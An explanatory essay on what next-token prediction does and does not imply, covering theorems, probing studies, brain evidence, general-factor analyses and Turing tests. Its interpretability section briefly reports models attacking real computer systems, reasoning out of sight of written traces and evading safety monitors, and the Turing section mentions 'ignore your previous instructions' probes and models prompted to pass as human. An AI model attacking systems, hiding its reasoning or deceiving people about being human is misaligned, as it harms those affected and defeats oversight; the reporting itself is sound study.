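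The guarantee concerns how closely a model's output resembles its training text, which may be false. If a fifth of the documents that discuss a medical myth present it as true, an ideal predictor's text about the myth will do the same about a fifth of the time. The guarantee is also an average over openings that occur in real documents, so a model could behave very differently after a strange prompt. It doesn't cover a model that has gone through post-training.

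The proof has mathematical limits too. It applies to recurrent networks, which carry a set of memory values forward from one token to the next. Most current language models are transformers, in which a mechanism called attention lets the computation at one position draw directly on earlier positions. The proof also assumes that training finds the lowest-loss model of a given size. In practice, developers use gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps and may stop at a worse model. Cao and Vempala leave open how much training text their procedure would need.

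Running time is the most serious limit, as factoring shows. A person can write "The prime factors of 8,633 are 89 and 97" by choosing the two primes and multiplying them. A next-token predictor sees the product first and has to find the primes, which takes more mathematical ability than the writer needed. Finding them is easy for a small number, but cryptographers assume that no efficient method exists for the product of two very large random primes, even though a tester can quickly check a proposed answer by multiplying. The theorem covers this case only because it allows the model a running time that can grow exponentially with k. An ordinary model with limited time will fail once the numbers are large enough.

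### What written steps add

Factoring is hard for a predictor partly because the text gives the answer without the steps that lead to it. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, considered training text that includes those steps. Malach proved that even a very simple next-token predictor can learn to approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, given a suitable training set for that function.

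The simple predictor in the theorem is linear, meaning that it scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of its inputs and picks the token with the highest score. It can't compute even "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two binary digits is 1, in a single step, but it can if it first writes down an intermediate result. For digits x and y, it writes a = 1 if both are 1 and a = 0 otherwise, which it can decide by comparing a weighted sum with a threshold. The written token becomes an input to the next step, which computes the answer as x + y − 2a. If both digits are 1, this gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

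The training set has to spell out these steps, which Malach describes as expensive and often impractical. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens that a task requires its "length complexity", and shows that a more complex model can sometimes need fewer. In one experiment, a network with 775 million weights and no attention learned to multiply four-digit numbers from worked examples, and did about as well as Goat, a transformer with 7 billion weights. A linear model trained on simple children's stories often wrote plausible, grammatical ones, so fluency in such stories is poor evidence of any sophisticated process.

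Malach's theorem shows that next-token prediction does not itself limit what a system can compute. We can infer much less from it about actual language models, because it relies on training data that spells out an algorithm, which leaves the system much less to discover. Text from the web contains some worked solutions, but often only the results.

### A planning task that training fails to teach

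People who doubt that predictors can plan often point out that errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error at each token has about an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, reply that such a model may still have learned a good plan, which a program that checks its output and backtracks after an error could recover. They are more concerned that training might not teach the model the plan at all.

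They tested this with a simple puzzle. Several paths lead out from a central point, each through its own chain of numbered stops. The model receives a shuffled list of all the links, along with the starting point and a goal at the end of one path. It has to list the stops from start to goal. An easy method is to begin at the goal and follow the links backwards, since only one link leads into each stop.

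During training, however, the model receives the correct answer up to each stop before it predicts the next one. After the first stop it doesn't need a plan, because it can look up the only link that leads onward. Once the model has learned this shortcut, only the first stop still provides information about how to plan. Getting that stop right takes a series of correct steps, and the penalty for a wrong guess doesn't show which step was wrong. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

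The models learned 200,000 training puzzles perfectly but failed on new ones of the same kind. When a puzzle had five paths, they chose the right one about a fifth of the time, no better than guessing. This happened with small transformers, the larger GPT-2 and Mamba, which has a different design. When Bachmann and Nagarajan started them on a random path, the models almost always followed it to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. When the training answers ran backwards from the goal, even models trained from scratch solved the puzzle. A method that hid the earlier part of the answer during training also worked on some of the easier puzzles.

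These results are compatible with both theorems. Malach's theorem requires training text that gives the intermediate steps before the answer, which here would be the path in reverse. Cao and Vempala assume that training reaches the lowest possible loss over all text of the same kind, and these models did not reach it. The models were also small and old by current standards, and a model that writes out its working can trace the path back from the goal before it answers. Even so, training can fail to produce a skill that would lower the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories pose the same difficulty, since an author may plan the backstory to fit a much later ending, but they did not test this.

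### Probes and interventions

To find out what a particular network has learned, researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. In a method called probing, they record the activations for many inputs and label each input with a fact about it, such as whether a customer's review is favourable. They fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that predicts the label from the activations. If the formula also predicts the labels of new inputs, the activations contain that information in an accessible form.

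The network might still not use the information. Researchers check this with an intervention, in which they change the activations and observe the effect on the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a well-known example from 2017 in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* A network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had a single unit whose value matched the reviewer's mood. The network wrote negative reviews when researchers fixed this unit at 0 and positive ones when they fixed it at 1.

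People use the term "world model" for anything from a rough summary of a situation to a full simulation of it. Li and colleagues propose a modest definition, which requires a representation of how things stand but not an ability to simulate the results of actions. For a finding to count as more than trivial, they add further conditions:

- **Simple:** a simple function, such as a weighted sum, can read the state of the world from the activations. A very complicated function might do the work itself.
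- **Learned:** a similarly simple function can't read the same state directly from the input.
- **Emergent:** the state isn't just what the network has to output.
- **Causal:** changing the representation changes the output in the way that the state would predict.

Accurate prediction alone doesn't show that a system has a world model. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues see no use in saying that such a program has a model of the game. Their definition therefore depends on how a system produces its answers, which addresses the same problem as Block's table of conversations. They also allow for partial success, in which a network uses a world model for some of its output and rules of thumb for the rest.

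### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place tiles on an 8 × 8 board and capture lines of their opponent's tiles by trapping them. Researchers trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from game records that listed only the squares where the players had moved. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) reports that later work used linear probes to recover the full board from the network's activations with more than 99% accuracy. According to *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), researchers could also control the network's predictions by altering its representation of the board.

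This is one of the best cases for a learned world model. One move can change the owner of many tiles, so the position can't be computed as a weighted sum of the listed moves. The network outputs a move, not a board, and the interventions show that it uses its representation of the board. But Li and colleagues note that the network also relies on various brittle rules of thumb, and later tests found its model of the board fragile.

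Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain how a model's representation of the board can be both real and fragile. Many squares don't affect which moves are legal next, so it seems odd that a next-token predictor would represent them. Rofin and colleagues traced how each part of the training signal contributed to the representation of each square.

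Part of the network's representation of the board comes from training to predict the next move. A second part comes from training to predict later moves. Attention lets the network use what it computed earlier in the game, so training can improve an early representation that only becomes useful later. The third part arises because the network uses the same weights at every position. When it learns to compute a square's state at a point where the square matters, it also computes it at other points. For squares that didn't affect the next move, Rofin and colleagues could not distinguish the first contribution from zero, but the other two were positive. The network therefore represented those squares, though less accurately than squares that did affect the next move.

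Rofin and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories while stopping later tokens from influencing earlier representations. The loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes could still find grammatical features about as well. The model could learn simple syntax without this influence, but needed it to predict the stories well. This isn't evidence of planning. In Gemma 2, a larger model from Google, the features that mattered most to later text contributed less than others to predicting several tokens ahead. The researchers concluded that information about future tokens arises mainly because neighbouring tokens depend on similar features.

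*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* describes small networks trained to predict the moves of a walker on a grid who has to reach a fixed destination in 20 steps. In the transformers, a linear probe could recover the walker's position and the elapsed time right after the attention stage. Recurrent networks predicted the moves equally well and must have kept track of the same information, but it did not appear at a separate stage. A researcher who looked only for such a stage could wrongly conclude that the recurrent networks had no internal map.

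### Places, dates and line breaks

Researchers have also found maps in language models trained on ordinary text. Dubois reports that linear probes can read geographical position and calendar time from Meta's Llama-2 model. Li and colleagues are more cautious, because statistics about which words appear together already contain a rough map of the world. For example, writers mention Lyon with Marseille more often than with Osaka. A probe may therefore find a pattern already easy to read in the training text, and Li and colleagues say more work is needed to show that the network learned its map in their sense.

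Their objection weakens the claim that the model does something clever with geography, but it doesn't support the claim that text contains only patterns of words, since those patterns include information about where cities are.

An Anthropic study provides stronger evidence that a network computes something. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not a picture of the page. Suppose each line has room for 60 characters and the current one has 55. A space and the word "sum" would fit, but a space and "arithmetic" would not. To predict the line break, the model has to keep track of how long the line is, how much room is left and how long the next word is likely to be.

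Gurnee and colleagues found that the model adds up token lengths and represents the running count as a position along a curve in several dimensions. Attention then transforms such curves so that the model can compare quantities. Interventions confirmed that the model uses this mechanism. Because the count restarts on each line, a fixed weighted sum over the whole input could not produce it.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tentatively explains the curve, which winds through about six dimensions, as a compromise between two ways of representing position. A separate feature for each of 100 possible positions would use up a lot of the network's capacity, while a single number would be too hard to read and compare precisely. The line break is itself a token, so predicting it is literally next-token prediction, yet the model does it by counting and comparing lengths.

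### A street map that does not fit together

In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi routes in Manhattan. According to the summary in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), the models predicted the next step of a route almost perfectly, but their internal representations often failed to match the street network. The models produced impossible routes, and small disturbances could make them fail.

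A model can predict taxi routes well with a bad map of the streets, because most taxis follow familiar routes. It can learn which turn usually comes next without working out how all the streets connect. A detour can then put it in a combination of position and destination that was rare in training, where its errors hardly affected the average loss. Cao and Vempala's guarantee has the same gap, since it averages over the openings that occur in real text. A high score on ordinary journeys is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform when a road is closed.

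Zhong and colleagues tried to improve the maps by training models to predict several tokens at once. This made the internal representations of places with the same future more alike, but it also encouraged impossible shortcuts. In a small example, the training data contained two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. Training on two steps at once strengthened a link from A to D, which never occurred in the data, because C and D both lead to E. They then added a penalty when the model's predicted internal states differed from those it reached one step at a time. They report that this produced more legal routes and better recovery from disturbances.

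Researchers found a nearly complete representation of the board in Othello-GPT but a defective map in the taxi models, although the training objectives were similar. We therefore can't infer from the objective alone whether a network has a coherent model of its subject. Finding out requires examining that network and testing it on unusual cases.

### "Just a predictor" and the predicting brain

Alexander argues that people who call a model "just a next-token predictor" confuse how the system was produced with how it works. Alexander compares the companies that choose a model's learning method to evolution, which produced the brain's. Learning by prediction then shapes both the network and the brain, but we can't tell what happens in the finished system from a description of that learning.

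The comparison is based on predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by correcting its predictions of sensory input. On this theory, a child learns addition partly because being able to add helps predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", much as being able to multiply helps a language model predict what follows "17 × 24 =". Alexander also points out that people are no more aware of the geometry of their brain activity than a chatbot is of its curves, and that nobody could have discovered the curves by asking Claude.

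The comparison is weaker than Alexander suggests. Predictive coding is one theory of the brain, and the post supports it with little more than a description from Wikipedia. Even if the theory is correct, children can affect the world they make predictions about. A child who wonders whether a cup will fall can push it and see. During pretraining, a model predicts text that people have already written, and its predictions have no effect on what comes next. Children also have hunger, pain and other motives that don't come from prediction.

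But Alexander's main conclusion requires only that a training objective can produce a mechanism that doesn't resemble the objective, so it doesn't depend on the brain. The line-break study gives a direct example. We can know that a system was trained to predict without knowing whether it does so by recalling a phrase, counting characters or keeping track of a board.

The way a system is trained still affects how it behaves. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models took a shortcut because of how training presented the answers, and GPT-4 decoded ciphers better when the hidden sentence was a likely one. Knowing how a system learned can help us predict where it will fail, even though it doesn't tell us everything the system can do.

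### How far inspection can be trusted in late 2026

Even the best of these studies explain only a small part of what a network does. A full account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines would not explain how it writes a poem or decides to refuse a request. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. That has proved difficult, and the team now prioritizes safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

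One of Lindsey's reasons is that models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more of what led to an answer. Anthropic has also used internal inspection to investigate why its models attacked real computer systems. Some of the monitors the company runs on its products are now based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, but Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

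The tools can mislead in several ways. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a method for reading the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The original version averaged over many positions in the text, and some added enough noise to corrupt the result. A new version gives little weight to unreliable groups of positions and filters out spurious words, and it more often finds the intermediate results the model uses in its reasoning. Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe the work as preliminary.

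In T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, researchers looked for the line-break mechanism in models that anyone can download. They found similar representations of position, but the automatically generated labels for individual features often didn't describe the features' role in counting, so someone who relied on the labels would have misunderstood the mechanism.

If a probe can read an internal representation, and altering that representation changes the output as expected, researchers have good evidence that the model has learned more than which words go together. A failed search is much weaker evidence that the model lacks such a representation, because the information may take a form that the probe can't read, as it did in the recurrent networks. Similarly, signs of a harmful plan are good reason to investigate a model, but a safety monitor may find no signs even when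 there is such a plan.

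## Whether language ability goes with other abilities in people and in models

Neuroscientists have two methods that resemble probes and interventions on a neural network. They can scan the brain to see which parts are active during a task, and they can test what people can still do after a stroke or other injury to those parts. Researchers have used both methods to find out whether people reason with the same parts of the brain that they use for language. If people did, anyone who spoke well would already have much of what reasoning requires.

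### The language network

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. Mahowald and colleagues draw on many fMRI studies of the language network, a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. These areas respond when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, read computer code, listen to music or think about what someone else believes. *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension* mentions one exception, a language area in the left frontal lobe.

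Whether logic relies on the brain's language areas took longer to settle. Monti (2009) compared judgments about whether a logical conclusion followed with judgments about who did what to whom in two sentences. Each task activated some brain areas that the other didn't, and both activated some of the same areas. But the language task probably also engaged areas that respond to mental effort of any kind, so the result is hard to interpret.

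That objection comes from Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, who ran a more careful test. They first located the language network separately in each of 29 adults by comparing responses to sentences and to lists of made-up words. Between 17 and 23 of these people then did each of three reasoning tasks, which also had an easier version for comparison:

- working out the rule that turns one list of numbers into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, compared with applying a rule they already knew;
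- judging harder syllogisms ("If the block is large, then it is not yellow. The block is yellow. So the block is not large") and easier ones;
- finding the odd one out among geometric patterns, hard and easy.

Sentences raised the signal in the language network by 1.55 percentage points more than made-up words did. Finding a rule raised it by only 0.26 percentage points more than applying one, and harder syllogisms and patterns didn't reliably raise it more than easier ones. The network responded strongly to both easy and hard syllogisms because people had to read them. Rule-finding and patterns instead engaged the multiple demand network, frontal and parietal areas active in many difficult tasks. Syllogistic reasoning engaged a third set of areas, so reasoning may not be a single ability in the brain either.

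### Patients who lost grammar and kept arithmetic

Aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, gives better evidence of whether a person needs a brain area than a scan, which can't show this. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, studied three men with severe aphasia and extensive damage to the left side of the brain. The men had to match sentences such as "The man killed the lion" and "The lion killed the man" to the right picture. They got between 32 and 49 out of 100 right, when guessing would give about 50.

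The same men could solve subtractions such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59, where order matters much as it does in those sentences, and could work out expressions with nested brackets. One of them had been a university professor with advanced knowledge of mathematics, so the group was not typical. All three could also still match most single words to pictures, so the study separates arithmetic from grammar more clearly than from language as a whole.

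One of the three, S.A., took part in the study by Kean and colleagues about two decades later, at age 78. He found 19 of the 25 number rules he tried. G.S., a 50-year-old man with similar damage, found 39 of 40. Neither man's score differed reliably from those of 40 healthy people of similar age. On a standard test of completing patterns, both did better than about 96% of people their age. Two patients are very few, but even one such case counts against the claim that adults can't reason without grammar. The patients couldn't take the syllogism test because it uses sentences, so the evidence on pure deduction comes only from the scans.

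### Fluent speech with weak reasoning

Most people with aphasia do not keep their other abilities so well. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared 37 stroke patients who had aphasia with 23 who did not. The patients arranged pictures into a story, which requires reasoning but no speech. Those with aphasia earned 35% of the available points, and the others earned 61%. The two groups scored almost the same on matching faces.

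Scores on the picture task correlated weakly (just under 0.3) with comprehension and with the ability to repeat what someone said, and had no reliable relation to fluency. Five patients with Wernicke's aphasia had the lowest average score. People with this condition speak easily but often use wrong or invented words and understand little of what others say. Fluent speech can therefore occur with weak reasoning, but these patients had also lost much of their language. Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, is a closer match to the worry about chatbots, because many people who have it talk fluently and sociably despite an intellectual disability.

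Baldo and colleagues think that language supports reasoning, perhaps because people talk themselves silently through a problem. Kean and colleagues suggest instead that strokes often damage neighbouring areas together. *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area* (Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher, 2012) makes this plausible. Baldo and colleagues adjusted for the amount of damage, which was about four times as large in the patients with aphasia, but not for its location. Damage to neighbouring areas can explain both the patients who lost their reasoning and the two who kept it, so it is the better explanation for adults.

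Language may still matter while people are learning to reason. Baldo and colleagues also tested "Chelsea", a woman born deaf who had no access to language until she was 32. She did well on several visual tasks but badly on those that needed reasoning. She had probably missed much else besides language, so the cause is uncertain. Kean and colleagues say their own results leave the question open.

### What a double dissociation proves

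If a patient with brain damage can calculate but can't follow a sentence, the reason might be that calculation is easier. Researchers therefore look for a second patient who can follow sentences but can't calculate. Together, the two cases are called a double dissociation, and they show that neither ability depends entirely on the other or on a single mechanism that serves both.

Some patients with aphasia can reason well despite impaired language. The evidence for the reverse, impaired reasoning with good language, is less clear-cut. The more damage people have to the multiple demand network, the worse they do on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Some people also talk well but reason poorly.

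A double dissociation doesn't show that two abilities developed independently or that they rarely work together. Either ability may also have separable parts. For example, *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes a patient with aphasia who could hardly recall number facts but was excellent at working out new ones from those the patient knew. A double dissociation in people also isn't direct evidence about machines, because a language model is under no biological pressure to divide its work as the brain does.

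### Two versions of one fallacy

Mahowald and colleagues use the brain evidence to argue against the inference that a system good at language must be good at thinking. They also reject an inference that critics of language models often make, that a system bad at thinking must be a bad model of language. The second inference is the contrapositive of the first, so a single system with good language and poor reasoning refutes both.

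Mahowald and colleagues thought that the models of 2023 and early 2024 were better at language itself than at the other abilities needed to use it. GPT-2 could already continue "The meaning of life is" in grammatical sentences, but what it wrote made little sense, for example that "people are just machines". GPT-4 wrote sensibly, but it and its contemporaries were unreliable in four abilities that ordinary conversation draws on: formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation, and understanding other people. When models did well in these areas, developers had often given them extra training on such tasks or connected them to other software. Mahowald and colleagues concluded that predicting the next word was enough for formal competence (knowing the rules and patterns of a language) but not necessarily for functional competence (using the language in the world).

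Part of this verdict is now out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 zero out of ten for reasoning about new problems, and gave GPT-5, released two years later, seven. In mathematics, the score rose from four to ten. The research group Epoch AI's capability index, which combines benchmark results, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A growing share of improvement comes from post-training, which fits the view that pretraining alone was not enough.

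Progress has still been uneven. In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that these two leading models scored 0.43% and 0.18% on unfamiliar interactive tasks. Nobody could have guessed those scores from how well the models wrote. Later models have done better.

### Why test scores go together in people

Abilities can depend on separate parts of the brain and still go together across a population. Similarly, people with long arms tend to have long legs, although losing a leg doesn't shorten the arms. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

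A correlation measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose five people take a vocabulary test and a puzzle test, and we write each score as a distance from the average:

| Person | Vocabulary | Puzzles | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| B | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 5. The squares of the scores add up to 10 for each test, so the correlation is 5 ÷ √(10 × 10) = 0.5. This is close to the average correlation between real mental tests, which is 0.45 to 0.50 according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023). A correlation of this size still allows many exceptions. For example, E has the best vocabulary but is only average at puzzles.

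When all the correlations in a set of tests are positive, psychologists can calculate one score that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. They call what it measures the general factor, or *g*. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, this score accounts for a share of the variance equal to

(1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K.

If every pair of ten tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 5.5 ÷ 10, or 55%, of the variance in scores. In real studies of people, it usually explains 40% to 50%.

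The calculation doesn't show why the scores go together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) explains that some psychologists think *g* reflects one underlying cause, such as the speed of mental processing. Others think that each test draws on many small processes and that any two tests share some of them, or that abilities help one another grow during childhood. All these accounts predict positive correlations.

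Vocabulary predicts other test scores well partly because people learn most words without a teacher. They work out the meaning from context, so someone with good reasoning and memory will pick up more words from the same books and conversations. Schooling also improves both vocabulary and other abilities. A vocabulary score therefore reflects years of learning, which fluent speech alone can't show.

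### The general factor in language models

Researchers can do the same calculation with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests, once there are enough capable models to compare. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) was an early attempt. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.56 from a study of 29 models.

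Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample, 591 models that anyone could download, after removing thousands of near-duplicates. Their 12 tests all correlated positively with each other, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Scores on the three reading tests correlated at 0.67 to 0.69 with scores on a set of school mathematics problems. Models that did better at reading therefore usually did better at mathematics too, and the link was stronger than is usual between mental tests in people.

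More recent models show the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. The paper treats this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which may measure the same thing. Ilić and Gignac also note that their tests were all verbal or mathematical, and they avoid calling the shared factor "intelligence".

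One obvious objection is that the factor merely reflects size. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general score and its number of weights. Suppose that two tests each have this correlation with size and a correlation of 0.73 with each other. The correlation that remains among models of the same size is

(0.73 − 0.54²) ÷ (1 − 0.54²) ≈ 0.62.

So model size explains some of the link, but most of it remains. Training data is harder to rule out as an explanation because larger models usually also train on more text, much of it shared between models, and Ilić and Gignac had no measure of this. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research that closely links scores to the computing power used in pretraining, which depends on both model size and the amount of training data.

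Krakauer adds that newer models tend to be better at everything, which raises all the correlations, and that developers work to improve their results on known benchmarks. In a sample of 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 90% of the variance. When Krakauer grouped the models by release date and used four benchmarks, the share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 onward. Reasoning models had been released by then, and their strengths in mathematics didn't always extend to general knowledge.

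The last figure comes from only four models, so the fall may be due to chance. If it is real, specialised training is making one ability a less reliable sign of another. The general factor would still be a useful summary of how models have differed so far, but it would be a poor guide to a model trained in a new way.

### An uneven profile

A general factor describes how models differ from one another, not whether any one model is equally good at everything. A model could score higher than every other model on ten tests and still fail half of them by human standards. Hendrycks and colleagues measure this directly by comparing models with a well-educated adult in ten areas, worth ten points each. The areas come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research on human test scores.

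| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

An educated adult who did well in reading, mathematics and general knowledge would almost certainly remember a conversation from the day before. Products often hide a model's lack of such memory by putting a lot of earlier text into the model's input or searching a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can create a false impression of general ability. Someone assessing a whole product might reasonably count these workarounds as part of its abilities.

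The total score depends on debatable choices. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights, under which a system can earn nine points for speed and lose only ten for having no lasting memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to adding up the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend publishing the whole profile of scores, since a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia.

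By August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues had not added newer models to their project page. Epoch AI's index shows that models have improved considerably since GPT-5, but the index is a single number, so it can't show which gaps have closed.

### What fluency predicts

In people, skill with language is real but limited evidence of other abilities. If someone's vocabulary is better than that of about 98% of people, and vocabulary has a correlation of 0.5 with another test, the best guess is that this person will do better than about 84% of people on that test. If the scores follow a bell curve, there is still about a one in eight chance of scoring below average. Fluent speech is weaker evidence than vocabulary, and a lack of it can mislead badly. MIT's *Separating logic and language* makes this point about non-native English speakers, whose difficulties with the language don't show how capable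 they are.

Language skill is a much less reliable sign of other abilities in a language model than in a person. A person usually builds a large vocabulary from limited experience, using abilities that are useful elsewhere, but a model can get its vocabulary from trillions of words of text. In Malach's experiment, a small model wrote plausible children's stories, which shows that a model may write fluently and have few other abilities.

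Fluency also hardly varies among leading models, so it can't explain differences between them. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 full marks for writing, so GPT-5 could not score higher. Comparing the two models' prose would have missed the improvement in reasoning. Scores on harder reading tests are more informative because models still differ on them, but the correlations between these scores and other abilities come from models that developers trained in similar ways.

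A system with uneven abilities can still be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before one that matches an educated adult in every area. One kind could design a virus capable of causing a pandemic, and another could carry out a long cyberattack on a power grid or a bank. Neither would need musical ability or quick reactions, so a model could do one of these things with a total score well below 100%.

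## Tests of conversation, grammar and meaning

Leading models write fluently, but linguists still disagree about whether they have learned a language. Part of the disagreement is about which tests count. A model may be able to hold a conversation, distinguish good grammar from bad, or follow an unfamiliar instruction. Success at one is weak evidence that it can do the others.

### The Turing test with a human rival

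Turing's judge questioned a human witness and a machine witness together, but many later versions had only one witness, and the judge decided whether it was human. These versions are easier for a machine to pass because the judge can call almost every witness human. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time, but they recognised real people as people only 67% of the time. In *Who are you?* (2026), more than 1.5 million people played a public game of two-minute chats and were right in 60% of their games against bots.

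Jones and Bergen returned to Turing's three-player format in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) and published a fuller account in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge exchanged typed messages with both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. After exclusions there were 1,023 games, and half of them had eight messages or fewer.

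The language models received one of two prompts. The short one told the model to convince the judge that it was human, and supplied background such as recent news. The persona prompt added a character to play, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Judges chose the machine as the human in these shares of games:

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
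|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If judges could not tell GPT-4.5 from a person, they would choose it as the human about half the time. They chose it 73% of the time, so they evidently noticed some difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

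Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new people and a 15-minute limit. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that, with the persona prompt, judges chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and Llama in 56%. They chose ELIZA in 17%.

Without the persona prompt, GPT-4.5's score fell by half and was not reliably better than ELIZA's, although the model's weights and grammatical ability were unchanged. A pass therefore depends heavily on the prompt, and a Turing test score can change greatly while the model's abilities stay the same. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

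A newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, was also able to write its own prompt. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) asked it to do so from the game description that human players received, then ran the test in Finnish. They expected judges to do better than in English because models are trained on much less Finnish text. In 36 games, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Their measure is right verdicts minus wrong ones, divided by the total, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges scored 1 ÷ 36, or about 0.03. With so few games, the study could not rule out that judges were somewhat better or worse than chance.

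### The ELIZA effect and the judges

ELIZA, the chatbot from the 1960s, follows simple rules that turn a person's words into stock replies. If someone says they are worried about an exam, it might reply by asking how long they have been worried. Researchers now call the tendency to attribute human qualities to such a program the ELIZA effect. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that their judges could recognise a weak chatbot.

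Judges mistook ELIZA for the human in 23% of its games, the rate expected if they recognised the program in 54% of games and guessed in the rest. Some of any machine's score comes from judges' mistakes, so comparing it with ELIZA's score is more informative than looking at the raw score alone. GPT-4.5 with a persona scored so much higher than ELIZA that the ELIZA effect cannot fully explain its result.

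The judges' questions explain much of the result. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning, including current events, in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried tricks such as telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few did. When they explained their verdicts, they cited the witness's writing style far more often than its knowledge or reasoning. Ignorance was a good clue that a witness was human, since people often don't know things that a chatbot would. Bergen now thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

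Style also misled the Finnish judges. One asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. The first answer said not to worry so much about other people's opinions. The second recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge picked the first because of a missing comma and its colloquial word forms. Segersven and Henttonen use this exchange as an example of judging by language. Judges who did this were wrong more often than right, while those who probed for known weaknesses of AI did better.

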